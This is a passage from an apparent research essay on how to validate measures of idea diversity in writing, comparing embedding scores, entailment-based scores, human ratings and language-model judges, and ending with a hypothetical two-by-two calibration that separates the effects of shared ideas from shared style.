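Tevet and Berant also compared ways of collecting human ratings. They recommend asking people to rate the diversity of a whole set from 1 to 5, instead of the similarity of each pair. In a separate test on replies generated by a language model, whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the model's randomness setting, compared with 0.74 for pair ratings. The pair ratings also cost three times as much. But the randomness setting mostly changed the wording of the replies, so these correlations are only indirect evidence about the best way to rate ideas.

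In the pilot studies, raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses, and they gave varied sets low diversity ratings when the responses were badly written. In the main study, each rater therefore wrote a response to the prompt, rated the quality of one response in the set, and then rated the set's diversity, with instructions to ignore quality. The results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each.

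Convergence in a large population is hard to see in small sets of answers. Suppose the number of equally common ideas in a town falls from 50 to 25 from one year to the next. A random set of ten answers contains 45 pairs, so the average number of pairs that share an idea rises from 0.9 to 1.8. A rater who sees one set from each year is unlikely to notice the change.

Researchers can detect a small change in diversity by having people rate many sets of ideas. If the ratings of different sets have a standard deviation of one point and the true change between years is 0.1 points, they need about 1,600 sets from each year for an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten ratings per set, at the 18 cents per rating that Tevet and Berant paid, that would cost about $5,600. Many research teams could afford this, though few seem to attempt it.

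### Contradiction and entailment

Human ratings can also help validate measures that don't use embeddings. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) used a model that classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran it on every pair of replies in a set, in both directions. Each contradiction adds 1 to the set's diversity score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing. A refined version replaces each 1 with the model's confidence.

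On the replies from the content test, the refined score had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings. Its correlation with the writers' instructions was 0.62, compared with 0.59 for Sentence-BERT and 0.63 for the human ratings. The confidence intervals overlap, so none of the three was clearly better correlated with the instructions than the others.

Entailments seem to provide most of the useful information. The number of entailments correlated with the human ratings at −0.65, and the number of contradictions at 0.46. But the published figures aren't quite consistent. Stasaski and Hearst also tried a version that counts neutral pairs as fully diverse. With five replies and 20 ordered pairs per set, that score is always 20 minus twice the number of entailments, so its correlation with the ratings should be 0.65 rather than the 0.40 they report. Someone should recalculate these figures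 before relying on the differences between versions.

An entailment model is appealing for comparing the town's answers about traffic because it should find a contradiction between Emil's answer and Farah's, and entailment between Ana's and Ben's.

The score, contradictions minus entailments, reflects disagreement more than variety. If six residents of a town make six unrelated proposals, every pair is neutral and the town scores 0. If three residents in another town want Mill Street closed and three want it open, counting each pair in both directions gives 18 contradictions and 12 entailments, so the town scores 6. Counting only entailments, with fewer meaning more variety, would rank the two towns correctly.

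The method is also slow on large collections. Scoring every pair among 20,000 comments takes about 400 million runs of the model, and there is no shortcut like the one for the homogeneity score. The model was also trained on pairs of sentences, so researchers would probably need to reduce essays to key points first.

### Ratings of crowdsourced ideas

Cox and colleagues' system used embedding distances to choose phrases meant to inspire crowd workers to write varied messages about exercise. Evaluating the messages only with embedding distances would have been circular, because a success might have shown only that the system influenced the measure it was built on. They therefore also had people judge messages written without a prompt, with a random phrase, or with a phrase chosen for diversity.

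Coders sorted the messages into 239 categories and 53 broader themes. One set of raters ranked three groups of five messages, one group from each condition, by how repetitive they were. Other raters used a seven-point scale to judge how different two messages were, giving 2,430 ratings of 600 pairs.

All of these judgments favored the phrases chosen for diversity, which supports the system. The results for the random phrases depended on the measure. Messages inspired by these phrases had less dispersed embeddings than messages written without a prompt, but the coders mostly found a wider range of categories and the raters saw no difference. Someone who used only one of these measures could have reported convergence, divergence or no change.

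In *Interpretable Directed Diversity*, Wang, Venkatesh and Lim (2022) showed writers a diversity score based on embeddings while they revised their messages. Some writers also saw which words were lowering the score. This is a demanding test of the measure, because writers trying to raise the score may find ways to do so without having more varied ideas.

The 125 raters in this study got more guidance than most raters do. They noted the key concepts in each message and ticked how the two messages differed before rating the difference from 0 to 100. They also practiced on three pairs, which then stayed on the screen alongside the average ratings those pairs had received in a pilot study. The raters rated messages as more different when the writers had received the score with detailed explanations than when the writers had received no feedback. This result mostly matched the embedding scores.

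Wang and colleagues left two kinds of feedback out of the rating study because neither had raised the embedding scores. A validation needs such cases, because raters who see only the groups that scored as more diverse can't discover diversity that the measure missed.

### High agreement on machine-written text

Some recent studies report close agreement between embedding scores and people. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of AI agents discussed a topic and wrote research proposals. Five doctoral students in AI each made 100 comparisons between two sets of proposals, choosing the set with more diverse research ideas without knowing how the agents had been organized. The Vendi score agreed with the majority of the students 87% of the time, mean pairwise distance 81%, and a score based on similarity to the average embedding 82%.

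If all five students judged the same 100 comparisons, the margin of error for the 87% is about seven percentage points. The ranking of the three scores is therefore uncertain, but all three did far better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The measure may not be as accurate for a human population. Chen and colleagues made every proposal follow the same format, with a title, a motivation, a hypothesis and a sketch of the method, partly to keep differences in style and length out of the embeddings. The scores therefore agreed with the students' judgments on texts that could vary little in style, whereas studies of AI-assisted writing compare groups whose styles differ.

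The differences in diversity were also large. Agents playing junior researchers had an average Vendi score of 8.08, and those playing experts from different fields had 4.65. Year-to-year changes in a population are probably much smaller, and accuracy falls as differences shrink. Suppose a score is the true diversity plus random error, and it correctly identifies the more diverse of two sets 87% of the time. If the true difference between the sets were a tenth as large, it would be right only 54% of the time. Averaging over many sets would reduce the random error, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a change in style that affects all the later texts.

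A researcher can test directly how sensitive the measure is to small changes. They could start with 100 essays by unaided writers, replace 5, then 10, then 20 of them with essays that all make the same proposal in different styles, and recalculate the score each time. The score may hardly change even with 20 replacements, because pairs made up of two replacement essays would be less than 4% of all pairs.

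In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, rate the diversity of sets of four sentences on a five-point scale. Other language models had written the sentences from lists of everyday words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". The main comparison excluded pairs of sets whose ratings differed by less than half a point. Embedding scores agreed with GPT-4o on 72% to 81% of the remaining pairs, while self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, agreed on only 48% to 53%.

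That gap overstates how much better embeddings do on ordinary writing. Many of the sets were deliberately bad, with shuffled words or nonsensical sentences, and self-BLEU usually disagreed with GPT-4o about those sets. On the fluent sets, the three-word version of self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 67% to 74% of cases. An embedding-based version of the Vendi score agreed in 72% to 80%, a lead of 4 to 10 percentage points depending on which model wrote the sentences.

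The kind of diversity a score is meant to capture also matters. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a diversity score for AI training data and report that it agrees with people better than earlier scores do. They count it as an advantage that embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. This makes sense for training data, where a variety of styles can be useful. But agreement with people about diversity in this broad sense doesn't validate a score as a measure of the diversity of ideas.

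### Disagreement and confusion among raters

People often disagree about which of two sets of texts is more diverse. Zhang and colleagues had five people with linguistic training choose the more diverse set in each of 70 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.45. If the raters chose each option about equally often, two raters picked the same set roughly 72% of the time on average.

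Disagreement between raters limits how well any score can appear to perform. Suppose each pair has a right answer and every rater independently misses it at the same rate. A kappa of 0.45 then implies that each rater is wrong about one time in six, so even a flawless score would match an individual rater only about 84% of the time. Agreement of 80% would therefore be close to the best possible. Training raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Raters in the study by Wang and colleagues judged practice pairs first, but the average correlation between one rater's judgments and the group's was still only 0.48.

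Raters can also confuse variety of wording with variety of ideas. When Tevet and Berant asked people to rate only the form of the replies, sets with varied content still got higher ratings. These ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with variety of content, compared with 0.34 for distinct n-grams. The higher ratings were partly justified, because the sets with varied content also had somewhat more varied wording. But the gap between the correlations suggests that content influenced the raters' judgment of form, and form probably influences judgments of content too. This may also explain why admissions essays written after ChatGPT's release got higher creativity ratings.

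Asking raters whether two answers recommend the same thing should help, because that question is more concrete than how diverse the answers are. The researcher can define what counts as the same before the rating begins. Raters can also work from key points or neutral rewrites. For identical sentences like Chloe's and Dev's, the researcher would have to ask the writers what they meant.

### Language models as judges

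Language models can rate far more texts than people can, but they have biases of their own. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, it picked the second set 87% of the time. They solved this by having it score each set from 1 to 5 and averaging the scores from five runs. They also put eight examples into its instructions, chosen because human raters had agreed about them.

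With these changes, GPT-4o matched individual human raters 80.6% of the time on the 70 pairs, close to the estimated ceiling of 84%. But all 70 pairs were fluent, so the comparison didn't test whether GPT-4o agrees with people on the shuffled and nonsensical sets, where embedding scores had their largest advantage over self-BLEU.

A bigger concern is that a language model used as a judge may share the embedding model's biases. Both are trained on large collections of text, and polish, tone or format may affect the results of both. If both rate AI-assisted essays as similar for that reason, their agreement gives the false reassurance that Jacobs and Wallach warned about. A researcher can check for this by having people edit the style of some essays without changing the ideas. If the language model then rates the edited set as less diverse, it isn't a suitable standard for measuring the diversity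 of ideas.

### Longer answers and creativity ratings

Creativity research shows how text length can interfere with validation. In a common test, people think of unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and researchers score each answer by its semantic distance from the object, usually one minus the cosine similarity between the two. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* reports that these scores predict human ratings of creativity. Both the scores and the human ratings also rise as people spend longer on the task.

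But the number of words in an answer affects its score. *Are longer verbal expressions really semantically more similar to each other?* (Forthmann, Günther and colleagues, 2020) traces this bias to the word embeddings. It appears when at least one dimension of the embeddings has a nonzero average across the vocabulary. That average acts like the part that all words share in the example of averaging Reddit comments, so longer expressions look more similar to everything else.

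According to *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, longer answers get lower semantic distances from latent semantic analysis, an older way of computing word embeddings, but people tend to rate them as more creative. Someone who explains in detail how to turn a brick into a bookend could therefore get a lower semantic distance but a higher creativity rating than someone who states the same idea briefly.

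*Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to Divergent Thinking is Biased by Elaboration*, a 2019 paper by Forthmann and other co-authors, demonstrated the bias with a simulation. Removing common words such as "and" and "for" reduced the bias, and a correction based on simulated answers reduced it further. In the 2020 work, Forthmann and colleagues proposed simpler transformations that shift the averages to zero.

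A diversity score's correlation with human ratings can't show whether text length is a problem. The correlation will be too low if length pushes the score and the ratings in opposite directions, and too high if it pushes them in the same direction. In the second case, the score may seem valid because it has the same bias as the ratings. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing validation texts of equal length.

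### A two-by-two calibration

A researcher can measure how sensitive a score is to ideas and to style with a small experiment. In a hypothetical example, two people separately write each of ten proposals about a town's traffic in each of ten styles, for a total of 200 texts of equal length. Readers who don't know the labels confirm that texts meant to share an idea make the same proposal. The researcher then calculates the mean cosine similarity for pairs of texts that share an idea, a style, both or neither.

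| | Same style | Different styles |
|---|---|---|
| Same idea | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Different ideas | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Sharing an idea raises the cosine similarity of two texts by 0.305 on average (0.31 when the styles match and 0.30 when they don't). Sharing a style raises it by 0.065 on average (0.07 when the ideas match and 0.06 when they don't). The idea effect is nearly five times as large, which would make this a fairly good embedding model for measuring the diversity of ideas.

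Suppose the homogeneity score in the real study rose by 0.03. This is about 10% of the idea effect or 46% of the style effect, so either effect could explain the whole rise.

For ideas alone to explain the rise, the share of pairs with the same idea would have to increase by about 10 percentage points. This would happen if ten equally common ideas became five, which most people would consider a serious loss of diversity. For style alone, the share of pairs with the same style would have to increase by 46 points. If no two people had the same style before, about 68% of people would have to adopt the same one, because 0.68 squared is 0.46.

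Knowing how many people used the AI tool can help researchers decide between these explanations, and sometimes rule out style as the main cause. If 20% of writers adopted an assistant's style, both writers would share it in only 4% of pairs, which would add about 0.003 to the score. If 80% did, the shared style would add about 0.042, more than the entire rise.

A larger rise would be easier to interpret. If the score had risen by 0.10, style could account for at most 0.065 of that, and at least 0.035 would have to come from something else. This holds only if the ten styles differ at least as much as real writers' styles do, and if length and membership haven't changed. The calibration also treats two ideas as either the same or different, while real proposals can partly overlap, so the score could rise because the town's proposals became more alike, even if no more pairs share an idea.

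The researcher should repeat the calibration for each embedding model, and leave out one proposal at a time to see how much the effects depend on any single one. It's also worth asking raters to judge how similar the ideas are in a sample of pairs from each cell. If their ratings rise noticeably when only the style matches, the raters share some of the score's bias, and their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it seems.
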